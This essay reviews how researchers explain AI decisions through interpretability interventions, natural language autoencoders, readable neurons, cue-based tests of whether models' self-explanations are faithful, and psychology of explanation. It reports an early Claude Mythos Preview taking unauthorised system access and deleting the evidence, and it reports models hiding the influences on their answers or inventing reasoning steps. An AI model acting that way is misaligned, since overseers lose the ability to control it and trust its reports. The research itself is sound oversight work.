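
The person activation has no influence on whether the robot stops. A probe could still read it without error, and it would predict most of the robot's stops if most of the things that come close to the robot in a hospital are people. These results could easily lead someone to conclude, wrongly, that the robot stops for people.

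Now suppose the weight on the person activation is 0.3. In the recorded case, the score is 2.3 with the person and 2.0 without, so the robot would have stopped either way. If something is further away and the closeness activation is only 0.4, the score is 1.1 with the person and 0.8 without, so the robot stops only if the person is there. A general finding that the model takes people into account would be true, but it would not show whether a person was the reason for a particular stop.

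Researchers therefore try to change the pattern after they have found it. They run the model again on the same input, remove, strengthen or replace the pattern at the layer where it appears, and let the remaining layers calculate as usual. If the output changes, and an equally large change to an unrelated pattern does not have the same effect, the output depended on the pattern. This is like replaying a crash with one condition changed, except that the change is made inside the model. It is easier in one respect, because researchers do not have to guess how a pedestrian would have reacted.

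In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A feature for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin", which suggested that the model first worked out the state and then its capital. But the feature might have been active only because the question mentioned a Texan city, without affecting the answer. When the researchers suppressed it and activated a feature for California instead, the model answered "Sacramento", so it was using the state feature to find the capital. The researchers had found these features in a second, more readable network trained to imitate the model, but the intervention changed the original model's answer, so the finding is unlikely to be true only of the imitation.

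Suppressing a feature does not always confirm what it seems to mean. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that became active when researchers asked a model for the colour of grass. Both responded to text about green and made green-related words more likely. Suppressing the first changed the answer from green to red, but suppressing the second had no effect. The second feature fed into others related to the numerical codes programmers use for colours. When the researchers asked for the code for green, suppressing the second feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

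The researchers then gave Claude Opus 4.7 ten groups of similar-looking features and asked it to pick out the one in each group that would change a given answer. They scored its rankings on a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing would average 0.5. With the standard descriptions of each feature, it scored 0.446, barely better than guessing. When it could also see which later features each one fed into, it scored 0.355. A description of what a feature responds to is therefore a poor guide to what the feature does when several candidates look alike, though descriptions may work better in ordinary cases.

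### Putting internal states into words

Testing features one at a time takes a lot of work, and a newer method instead describes an internal state in ordinary English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two models together. The verbaliser receives the activations from one layer of the model under study and writes a short description. The reconstructor tries to recover the activations from that description alone. Training rewards the verbaliser when the reconstruction is close to the original. The test is indirect because, as Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains, nobody knows what an activation encodes, so a description can't be checked against the truth.

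A natural language autoencoder (NLA) uses a separately trained copy of a model to describe the model's activations in words, so its description is different from the model's own account of why it acted. The description can reveal things the model never writes. When a Claude model was partway through a rhyming couplet, for instance, the description mentioned a plan to end the next line with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, reconstructed the activations from both versions and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time.

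The main philosophical criticism came in October 2026, when Šekrst and Geld argued in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a good reconstruction shows only that a description identifies the right state, not that it correctly describes what the state does. They imagine a description that lists words the state responds to, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and then explains that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the list to recover the state. If someone replaced the explanation with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only by however much the new words affected the reconstruction, regardless of whether the claim was true.

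They find support in an experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who deleted individual claims about the input text from NLA descriptions. Deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, so accuracy matters somewhat. But deleting a false claim on a related subject did more harm than deleting an unrelated one, which suggests that the reconstructor benefits from related claims even when they are false. The rate of invented details also stayed flat during training. The experiment did not test claims about the model's reasoning, which would matter most to an investigator.

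*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found a further problem in an artificial setting where the correct descriptions were known. Verbalisers and reconstructors trained together developed private codes, in which the reconstruction relied on false wording. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found little sign of hidden codes in their own NLAs when they paraphrased the descriptions. Codes are therefore a risk of the training method, but not an established fault in those NLAs.

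Šekrst and Geld are right about what the score measures, but the NLA's developers do not rely on the score alone. They advise people to look for recurring themes, treat them as hypotheses and confirm them by other means, as they did with the rabbit. Šekrst and Geld accept that this is good advice but argue that it fails where it matters most, for example when the question is whether a model believes it is being tested. Editing prompts to make them more realistic moved the NLA's measure of this belief in the expected direction. Some internal state therefore differs between tests and real use, but it might be responding to artificial wording rather than reflecting a belief. Šekrst and Geld suggest changing the part of a description that concerns the state's role, then using any difference in the reconstruction to steer the model. This would expose claims that have no effect, but it would be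 less useful for choosing between two names for the same state, since both might predict the same change.

In November 2026, Bazzani and Mossing tested NLAs on a question very close to why a model gave its answer (*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*). They showed Qwen3-8B 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct answers marked by a black square, followed by one with a wrong answer marked. If Qwen got the last question wrong, they removed the misleading mark and asked again. A changed answer meant that the mark had influenced Qwen. Another model then had to determine, from the NLA's description alone, whether the mark had influenced Qwen's answer.

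The results improved early in training, then levelled off. Changes to the NLA's design that raised most of the other scores did not improve this one. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances. They cite work by Karvonen and others in which several methods of reading activations, including NLAs, were no better than the written transcript at predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. This evidence comes from a limited set of models and tasks, but it is not surprising, since a log of activations records only what happened. Bazzani and Mossing got the correct answers by running the model again without the mark.

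### Neurons are more readable than researchers thought

While the dispute over NLAs continued, other researchers found that a network's own parts may be easier to read than most of the field had believed. The older view was based on neurons that seemed to respond to several unrelated things, such as one in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, so concepts have to share neurons. Researchers therefore trained additional models, such as sparse autoencoders, to separate the concepts, but every finding then depended partly on how well the additional model matched the original.

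In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that researchers could trace a behaviour through neurons without needing more units than they would with a sparse autoencoder. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, went much further in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles" and estimates that, in the open model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 per cent of poles have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. Cammarata offers these figures only as a rough guide, and they depend on how many weak activations a researcher counts and on what qualifies as one job.

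A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested the idea on a newer model. Switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of the neuron activations studied raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. The researchers also had AI agents write a description of each neuron. With the description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text 95 per cent of the time, though random text makes that test fairly easy. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description. This repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage. They acknowledge that some neurons have unrelated functions.

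Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, November), examined both what activates neurons and what they contribute to the output. One neuron in an open model responds to prompts that look unrelated, some about the Gospel writer and others about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, but it adds the name "John" in both cases. An automated description of what activates the neuron did not mention John. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. In *Part 2*, neurons chosen for their apparent meaning could steer a model about as well as patterns found by training, and they helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in models.

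It is unclear how far these results extend. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models need to stay within the same 2.9 per cent rise in error. Within each of four model families, the share of neurons needed fell as models got larger, from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent in Google's Gemma 3. But the number rose, and the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest. Someone tracing a decision has to deal with all of those neurons, however small their share of the total. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, objects that the results depend on which prompts researchers study. People most want explanations when a model does something unexpected in an unfamiliar situation, and ordinary text may contain few such situations.

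Readable neurons give investigators better hypotheses and reduce the need for an imitation of the model. Investigators still have to intervene, since a neuron with a clear meaning can be as irrelevant to a decision as the person activation was to the robot's stop. Readable neurons also make the intervention harder to interpret. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. If an investigator switches off one neuron and nothing happens, that neuron may have played no part, or others may have been enough without it, just as a closed fire door would have stopped the delivery robot without the patient.

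### Investigating one decision

Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly at a full understanding of how models work. Lindsey explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that the team now puts more effort into immediate safety problems, including why models behaved badly in particular incidents. Bazzani and Mossing describe one such incident, in which an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, gave itself more access to a computer system than it was allowed and then removed the evidence. NLA descriptions of its activations presented the removal as an attempt to avoid detection.

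A log of the model's commands would show that it removed the evidence. The NLA's description adds a possible motive, which the commands alone could not reveal. To test whether that motive mattered, researchers could restart the model from just before the removal, weaken the state that the NLA described and see whether the model still removed the evidence. This would take many runs because language models usually choose their words partly at random. If the removal became much rarer, and weakening unrelated states had no such effect, researchers could conclude that the removal depended on that state.

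The description of the state could still be wrong. The model might have been tidying up at the end of a task, as programmers often do, and the NLA might have described this as something sinister. Researchers could look for a situation in which tidying up and avoiding detection would lead to different actions, just as the question about colour codes separated the two "green" features. Šekrst and Geld raise the same problem with an experiment in which researchers edited an NLA description from "rewarded" to "penalized" and the model's choices changed. The state clearly affected the choices, but it could have been a belief, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs.

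Investigators can answer some questions about a model's decision without access to its internals. To test whether a phrase in the prompt led the model to act, they can delete the phrase and run the model again. Lenders use related methods to score how much each factor counted in a credit decision. Internal access is most useful when nobody knows which phrase to delete, or when the cause is not in the prompt.

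Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English-speaking users in another language. In one case, NLA descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a Russian speaker, although nothing in the prompt pointed that way. This led the researchers to search the training data, where they found examples with translated prompts and untranslated replies. Intervening on the activations could have shown that the answer depended on a "Russian speaker" state, but only the training data could show how English prompts had come to produce that state.

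## Can a system truthfully say why it acted?

The nurse in the hospital corridor can't trace activations through a network, and would probably ask the robot why it stopped. A *self-explanation* is a system's own account, in words, of why it acted. How reliable it is depends on how the system makes its decisions.

### Robots with explicit goals and plans

Some robots run programs made of beliefs, goals and plans. A belief is a stored statement about the world, such as the robot's position. A plan is a rule that lists what to do when a certain event happens and certain beliefs hold. In *The “why did you do that?” button*, Koeman, Dennis and colleagues (2020) added a feature to such programs that lets users question a robot about its choices. Several researchers and organisations had called for such a feature.

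The software logs each step of the robot's decisions. When a user asks about an action, the software works backwards to the plan that contained it, then to the event that triggered the plan and the beliefs that made the plan applicable. It traces each belief to something the robot sensed, an earlier plan or the information the robot started with. In one example, a robot's goal is to hold some rubble. A user who asks why it performed the action "lift_rubble" gets an explanation that includes the robot's belief that it was at position (5, 5), and can click on that belief to ask where it came from.

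The team also logged the decisions of a small robot called Pi2Go, which has a switch on its side.

| Step in the log | What it adds to the answer |
|---|---|
| The robot adds two beliefs: there is an obstacle on its left, and its switch is pressed. | What it sensed |
| It finds two plans it could carry out: stop, or print a sensor reading. | The options it had |
| It selects the plan to stop, which requires a pressed switch. | The rule it followed |
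| It prints "Stopping Agent" and stops. | The action |

"It stopped because someone pressed the switch" is a faithful explanation, because the plan in the log is the one that stopped the robot. But it is incomplete. Both plans were available, so the switch alone doesn't explain why the robot stopped instead of printing the reading. Koeman and colleagues built their question-answering software for Gwendolen, a language in which a program by default takes whichever suitable plan its programmer wrote first. The explanations leave this out, and the team postponed questions about why a robot did not do something. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) addresses questions of the form "why this rather than that?" for similar programs. In its example, an agent fetches its own card before going to the kitchen for coffee, and even the simple question of why it fetched the card has a full answer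 with six parts.

A programmer writes the dictionary that turns a term such as "state(X)" into "the robot is in state X", so a wrong entry would produce a false sentence from a correct log. The explanation also goes back only as far as what the robot sensed. If a neural network misclassified a shadow as rubble, the robot could truthfully report that it believed there was rubble, but not why. Koeman and colleagues describe their software as a prototype without a formal evaluation, but the developers of a program for drones that inspect oil rigs said the software's explanations would be useful to their users.

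### An explanation from a language model is a second computation

When someone asks a language model why it gave an answer, it processes the conversation so far, including that answer, and writes more text. It has no list of plans to search. Eftekharizadeh (2026) points out in *What Would Falsify It?* that generating the explanation is a separate computation, which isn't guaranteed to use whatever produced the answer. The model could instead make up a plausible story from the question and the answer, as any reader could.

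Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives a simple example. Researchers asked a Claude model to add 36 and 59, and traced the calculation with the methods Lindsey and colleagues used for the question about the capital of Texas. The model ran two calculations in parallel. One estimated the sum and the other worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked how it had found the answer, the model described the standard school method, including carrying the 1.

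The schoolbook method does give 95, so the model's account justifies its answer. As an explanation of how the model reached that answer, the account was plausible but unfaithful. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic without such help. Its explanations therefore need not match its methods. The tracing method captures only a fraction of a model's computation, so it might have missed something, but the computation it found was not the schoolbook method.

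Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called a chain of thought, can affect the answer because the model processes it before continuing. It is therefore more likely to describe the cause of the answer than an explanation written afterwards, but it can still mislead. When Anthropic's researchers gave one model a problem that involved the square root of 0.64, they found internal features for the steps it wrote. When they asked for the cosine of a large number, the model wrote that it had done a calculation, but they found no sign of that calculation. If the prompt included a hint about the answer, the model sometimes worked backwards and wrote steps that would lead to the hinted answer.

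### Testing explanations with planted cues

Tracing takes a few hours of work even for a short prompt, so most researchers use a quicker test. They add a cue, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C", to a multiple-choice question, as Bazzani and Mossing did with their black squares. If the cue changes the model's answer from B to C, they check whether the model's explanation mentions it.

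Turpin and others published an early version of this test in 2023, using GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. One of their cues was a set of worked examples in which the correct answer was always A. The models then tended to choose A for the real question and give a different reason. The researchers read 426 explanations for answers that a cue had favoured, and only one mentioned the cue.

In January 2025, *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* found that models trained to reason at length mentioned cues significantly more often than other models, but still left out many. In May 2025, Chen and others reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used in 25 per cent of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent.

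Such percentages depend heavily on the method. *Lie to Me* (2026) put DeepSeek-R1 at 74.8 per cent, and suggests that this differs from the earlier result because its hints were more obvious, the model may have changed, and it counted more things as a mention. In a rough keyword count across 12 models, it also found that about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers did. Someone who sees only the answer would usually not learn about the hint.

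*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) found rates from 2.0 per cent for GPT-5.2 to 57.1 per cent for Qwen3-235B. When told to report hints, every model did so every time. This shows that the models could detect the hints, but not that they could tell which ones had affected their answers, because a model that mentions every hint would get the same score.

Explanations that small models write after answering are particularly unreliable. Eftekharizadeh gave models 2,116 questions, each with a sentence attributing a wrong answer to an expert. In three models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights, the sentence raised the share of answers that chose the wrong option by 64 to 68 percentage points. When asked why they had chosen it, three of the four models in the study credited the expert's opinion in at most 1.8 per cent of cases, and the fourth did so in 6.4 per cent.

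A fair test also has to count the times a model says it relied on information that did not influence its answer. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) asked models to end each answer with a line naming any information they had relied on. The researchers then removed the user's suggestion and asked the question four more times. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model had originally given the suggested answer but gave it at most once without the suggestion. They counted it as not influential if the model gave that answer at least three times without the suggestion, or had not followed the suggestion originally.

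| Model | Credited the suggestion when it was influential | Credited it when it was not |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% |

Nine of the eleven frontier models credited suggestions that had influenced them in at most 31 per cent of cases. GPT-5 mini did so far more often, but it credited suggestions nearly as often when they had made no difference, so its admissions are almost no evidence of influence. A model can also be accurate about one kind of influence and not another. Gemini 3.1 Pro credited an answer key in its system prompt (the operator's instructions to the model) in 92 per cent of the cases where the key had influenced it and in none of the cases where it had not.

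Undisclosed influence is less common than these figures might suggest, because frontier models rarely follow wrong suggestions. They did so on 0.6 to 5.9 per cent of trivia questions and 3.1 to 11.8 per cent of questions about common misconceptions. The problem has become rarer as models have improved, but most models still don't disclose when a suggestion has changed their answer.

A model that mentions cues more often is not necessarily more reliable. *Beyond What They Say* (2026) found that adding a misleading text cue could make models that process both pictures and text acknowledge cues more often and also make more errors. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) examined how six frontier models explained their mistakes about an author's age after learning the truth. The model that described the bias most fluently was also the most affected by it.

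### Does leaving out the cue make an explanation unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that cue tests confuse an unfaithful explanation with an incomplete one. A few sentences cannot describe everything a network does, so a chain of thought could leave out the cue and still describe some of the reasoning correctly. To test this, they took chains of thought that had failed the cue test and replaced each with three dots. In many settings, this changed the answer in more than 20 per cent of cases, so the text had played some part in producing the original answers.

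The models also answered the same questions many times. When the cue was the professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 chains of thought would mention it reached almost 90 per cent for a small Gemma model but stayed below 50 per cent for two Llama models. When the cue was a pattern of black squares or a hidden label, more attempts made little difference.

The objection is right that one omission does not make the rest of an explanation false, but how serious the omission is depends on the question. If someone wants to know why the model answered C rather than B, the professor's opinion is the most important part of the answer. A person who reads only one explanation also gets no benefit from the other fifteen.

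In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) raise a different problem, which is that cue tests produce less evidence as models become harder to mislead. They instead ask whether an explanation helps people or other models predict what the system will do next. In one of their tasks, a model decides whether a patient has heart disease and explains why. A second model then predicts its decision about a similar patient, first without the explanation and then with it. If the explanation raises the accuracy of these predictions from 80 to 84 per cent, it scores 20 per cent, because it has removed a fifth of the errors.

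Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, self-explanations scored between 11 and 37 per cent, which is good evidence that they contain some information about how models decide. They scored much higher on diabetes diagnosis, averaging 42.8 per cent, than on moral dilemmas, averaging 6.0 per cent. Between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the next decision wrong. For example, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not intervene when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved.

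Much of this benefit does not depend on self-knowledge. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. These outside explanations scored 28 to 33 per cent, only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points below the models' own. The models' own explanations consistently scored higher, which suggests that models have some access to their own reasons.

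### People also give wrong reasons

Psychologists had found something similar in people decades earlier. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson described how 52 shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. Forty per cent chose the pair furthest to the right, and only 12 per cent chose the pair furthest to the left. None of them gave the position as a reason, and when the researchers asked directly whether it might have mattered, almost all of them denied it.

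Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour by drawing on general ideas about what causes such behaviour, rather than by observing the cause directly. One of their main pieces of evidence was that people who had only heard a description of an experiment named much the same influences as those who had taken part. Mayne and colleagues later made the same comparison between models.

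Johansson, Hall and others went further in 2005 by asking people to explain choices they had not made. They showed 120 participants pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. In three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the swap at the time in only 13 per cent of these trials, and in no more than 26 per cent even counting those who said afterwards that they had suspected something. Some gave reasons that could only apply to the wrong photograph. One man said he liked the woman's earrings, although the woman he had chosen wore none. The researchers called this *choice blindness*.

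Later work found that people can do better in some conditions. In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), Ericsson and Simon argued that people can accurately report what they are attending to, especially if they think aloud during a task. They are less reliable when they have to infer a cause afterwards or never attended to it, as with the position of the stockings. In 2013, Petitmengin and others repeated the choice-blindness experiment, but for some choices an interviewer first helped participants recall in detail how they had decided. Participants noticed the swap in 80 per cent of those cases.

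Language models offer a rough parallel, since hints appear more often in the reasoning they write before an answer than in the answer itself. The parallel is only rough because training has shaped the chain of thought, which need not contain everything the model is using. But the shoppers were presumably sincere, so the human evidence shows that an inaccurate explanation need not be a lie. It also shows that people asked for their reasons may not give the real ones, though whether machines should meet a stricter standard is a separate dispute. Researchers have an advantage with a model because they can ask it the same question again without it remembering the first time.

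### Training models to report what influenced them

That advantage lets researchers train models to give better explanations. They can remove a piece of information, check whether the answer changes, and reward the model for reporting the result correctly.

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) describes training models to explain their answers faithfully by inserting words into questions. In one example, Jordan stays late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and the model answers that Jordan wants to be helpful. If inserting "secretly" before "stays late" changes the answer to Jordan wanting to take the credit, a faithful explanation should mention that word. The model was rewarded for mentioning an inserted word that had changed its answer or leaving out one that had not. The correlation between mentioning a word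 and being influenced by it rose from near zero to as much as 0.664, and reached 0.691 on a set of questions not used in training.

Cheah and colleagues also trained models to answer yes or no when asked whether an inserted word had changed their answer. The models became good at this, but still didn't mention the word when they explained their decisions. Identifying an influence when asked about it and disclosing it without being asked are therefore separate skills.

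Zhou and colleagues found a similar separation. They trained Qwen3-8B to acknowledge influential suggestions in its chain of thought. To measure how accurately it did so, they averaged its accuracy on influential and non-influential suggestions, so guessing would score 0.50. The model scored 0.74 in its chain of thought but 0.50 in its final answers. They then trained it on its own responses after correcting only the last line, which names the information it relied on. This raised the score for final answers from 0.49 to 0.86.

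A simple rule could achieve part of that improvement. Attributing an answer to the suggestion whenever the two match would score between 0.76 and 0.89, because models seldom give a wrong suggested answer unless the suggestion influenced them. It is harder to tell which matching answers the model would have given anyway. On answers that matched the suggestion, Qwen3-8B improved from 0.49 to 0.77, so it had learned more than the simple rule.

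What the model learned did not transfer to every kind of information. Its score rose by 0.24 for labels attached to a question, a kind of information it had not seen in training, but by only 0.01 for notes in the system prompt. A version trained only on users' suggestions became worse at reporting the influence of a search tool, and its score fell from 0.72 to 0.53. Training a model to disclose one kind of influence can therefore make it less likely to disclose others.

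It is also possible that trained models merely memorise a description of themselves. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Introspective Coupling* by training a model to describe how an earlier version of itself responded to hints. The training also changed the model's behaviour slightly. A memorised description would therefore be wrong about the new version in cases where, for example, only the old version would have changed its answer without the hint. When the two versions differed, the model described its current behaviour 79 per cent of the time for hints in exam questions, 82 per cent for judgements about personal disputes and 63 per cent for decisions to refuse a request. This happened only when the training also kept the model's behaviour close to the original. Otherwise, the explanations fitted the old version better.

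Accurate reports can even develop without any training in self-explanation. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) trained Qwen3-32B to make choices for 100 fictional characters. The character Gregor Samsa, for example, chose between washing machines according to how much he cared about noise, price and other features. The researchers set these preferences at random and never stated them, so the model could not find the right answer by common sense. After some training, its choices correlated with the preferences at 0.82, but its descriptions of how it chose correlated with its choices at only 0.25. With more training, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83. Smaller models of the same family also learned to choose well, but not to describe how they chose.

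### What a transcript cannot show

An explanation can be accurate without coming from the process it describes. A model that knows people often defer to experts might correctly guess that an expert's opinion had influenced it. Eftekharizadeh points out that if an explanation omits a cue, such as the expert's opinion, the model may have ignored the cue while writing the explanation, or used it without mentioning it. The text would look the same either way, so reading more of it cannot show which happened.

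Researchers therefore need evidence from inside the model, gathered with careful controls. Eftekharizadeh found a pattern in one model's activations that represented which answer the expert had named. Changing this pattern while the model was explaining itself altered the words it was likely to write next. Changing a control pattern, made by the same procedure with scrambled labels so that it contained no information about the cue, produced 61 to 76 per cent of the same effect. Most of the effect could therefore have come from disturbing the model at that point rather than from information about the cue. A fourth model passed one of the tests, but the real and control changes differed in size. Eftekharizadeh concludes that the experiments did not establish whether the explanations used the cue.

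The evidence is stronger for models that have learned to report accurately. Atkinson and colleagues measured which parts of a model mattered when it made choices and which mattered when it described them. The overlap averaged 0.34 in 32 models that described their choices accurately and 0.08 in 32 that did not, where 1 would be a perfect match. Guo and colleagues changed activations at many points in their model, and changes that affected its answers tended to affect its explanations too, with a correlation of 0.89. In a version whose explanations no longer matched its behaviour, the correlation was still 0.527. A fair amount of overlap can therefore occur without a faithful explanation, which supports Eftekharizadeh's demand for controls.

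Some uses of a self-explanation do not require it to be faithful. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) suggest treating self-explanations as arguments for people to evaluate. A doctor, for instance, can check a model's argument for a diagnosis against the patient's test results. But this check would not reveal whether the patient's race had influenced the model. Herrewijnen and colleagues also accept that people cannot safely act on an unfaithful explanation.

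They also doubt the tests. A missing comma can change a language model's answer, so a different answer after an edit may not mean that the edit's content mattered. Repeating each question several times, as Zhou and colleagues did, accounts for random variation between answers but not for sensitivity to small changes in wording. Information can also strengthen an answer the model would have given anyway, which a test that looks only for changed answers would miss.

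Most of the tests use short-answer questions and a cue that researchers planted. They reveal much less about an agent that takes hundreds of steps, where nobody knows in advance what to remove. They also miss causes outside the prompt, such as the translated training examples that led early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 to answer English speakers in other languages. The models in these experiments generally had no reason to hide anything, and Mayne and colleagues say it is unknown whether their results would hold for a model trying to conceal its reasoning. Zhou and colleagues warn that the same training labels could be used to teach concealment. They also worry that users will treat a model's statement that it relied on nothing as proof, and recommend checking such statements in high-stakes settings by rerunning the model with each piece of information removed in turn.

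## What are people asking for when they ask why?

A faithful explanation can still fail to answer the question. The delivery robot could correctly report that it stopped because a distance reading triggered a stop rule, but the nurse may have wanted to know why it didn't go round the patient, or whether it had broken down.

Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other. Miller argues that most researchers working on explainable AI had relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation, and that the people who understand a model best are badly placed to judge what helps a layperson. The review concentrates on everyday explanations of particular events, the kind the nurse wants.

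### Why this rather than that?

A *contrastive question* has the form "why this rather than that?" The philosopher Peter Lipton called what happened the "fact" and the alternative the "foil". People often leave the foil unsaid. In one of Miller's examples, someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed, but a bad one if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain that just as well.

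A good answer therefore cites a difference between the fact and the foil, and can ignore whatever they have in common. Miller imagines a program that classifies pictures of spiders, beetles, bees and flies. If someone asks why it labelled a picture "beetle" rather than "spider", the answer is that the animal has six legs rather than eight. If the foil is "fly", the answer should mention the eyes instead, since flies also have six legs. Neither answer lists everything that makes the animal a beetle, but each fully answers the question asked.

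A why-question is harder to answer when the foil is unstated. If a system takes "why did you stop?" to mean "why did you stop rather than not stop?", a full answer would have to include every cause of the stop, as Lipton showed. Miller suggests using the normal case as the foil. If the robot usually steers round people, the nurse probably wants to know why it didn't do so this time. Some philosophers deny that every why-question has an unstated foil. Van Bouwel and Weber think that people who are merely curious often want the whole chain of causes, and that contrastive questions come mostly from surprise.

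Miller cites studies by Lim and Dey in which users of context-aware applications, which respond to things such as a person's location or activity, often asked "why not" questions. But people do not always learn the most from the explanations they ask for. In a 2009 experiment, Lim, Dey and Avrahami showed more than 200 people examples of such a system at work, then tested how well they understood it. Participants received either no explanation or one of four kinds: why the system had acted as it did, why it had not done something else, how to get a certain result, or what it would do if its inputs changed. "Why" explanations led to better understanding and more trust. "Why not" explanations led to lower understanding, although those participants still performed adequately, and "how to" and "what if" explanations helped less than "why" explanations.

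This result doesn't refute the contrastive account, because the experiment measured how well people had learned the system's rules, whereas someone who asks "why not?" usually wants to clear up one puzzle. The result does suggest that a company training hospital staff to use a robot should not simply copy the answers that staff ask for when the robot surprises them.

### A few causes, chosen for the listener

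Even a simple event has more causes than people want to hear. Kahneman and Tversky wrote a story of a few paragraphs about a Mr Jones who dies when a truck hits his car, and another psychologist drew a diagram of it with over 20 events and 30 causes. Kahneman and Tversky asked people to complete a sentence beginning "if only". When Mr Jones had taken an unusual route home, people tended to wish he had taken his normal one. When he had taken his normal route but left early, they more often wished he had left at the usual time.

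People also prefer explanations that involve deliberate actions. In another experiment Miller describes, ice on a road caused an accident. Participants preferred the explanation that someone had sprayed the road on purpose to the explanation that someone had spilled water unintentionally, and they preferred the spill to a storm.

The choice also depends on what the listener already knows. The space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 partly because there was oxygen in the atmosphere, but "faulty seals" is a much better explanation because everyone knows that oxygen is present at every launch. Similarly, an engineer who already knows about the robot's stop rule needs to hear only which reading triggered it, while the nurse may need to hear that the rule exists. Miller adds that people should need fewer explanations as they get to know a system, so a system that explains every decision without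 being asked may become a distraction.

Statistics usually make poor explanations by themselves. Miller imagines a student who asks why they scored 50 per cent in an exam. Hearing that most of the class scored about the same would not satisfy the student, because it does not explain what caused any of the scores.

Most of this evidence comes from people reading short stories about other people. It is a good guide to what people will expect from a machine, but designers still have to test whether a given explanation helps.

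### Reasons and mere causes

People explain deliberate actions differently from other events. Malle (2005), in *Folk Theory of Mind*, compares two explanations that both mention a desire: "She bought milk because she wanted to make a cake" and "She was nervous because she really wanted to win the game." In the first, the desire is a *reason*. The woman acted in light of it, and it makes her purchase sensible. In the second, the desire is only a cause, because she didn't decide to be nervous.

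A reason has to be the person's own, so "she thought she was late" explains why someone rushed off even if she had plenty of time. People can also explain a deliberate action by its background ("Anne invited Ben for dinner because she is friendly") or by what made it possible, such as a week of practice before a basketball player's successful free throws. But about 80 per cent of explanations of deliberate actions give reasons. In one study of 20 behaviours, ratings of how intentional each one was predicted almost perfectly whether people would explain it with reasons or with causes.

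People extend this way of thinking to things that have no minds. In 1944, Heider and Simmel showed volunteers a film of two triangles and a circle moving around, and the volunteers described the shapes as having intentions and emotions. A nurse will probably understand a robot's explanation in the same terms. That understanding is fairly accurate for robots that run on stored beliefs, goals and plans, because a stored belief helps to select the plan. Before saying the same of a neural network, someone would have to show that an internal state plays a similar role.

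The distinction also shows why the message "Stopping to let you pass" was wrong when a wheel fault had halted the delivery robot. It gave a reason for a stop that had only a cause. A nurse who believed the message would wait in vain for the robot to move once the patient had passed.

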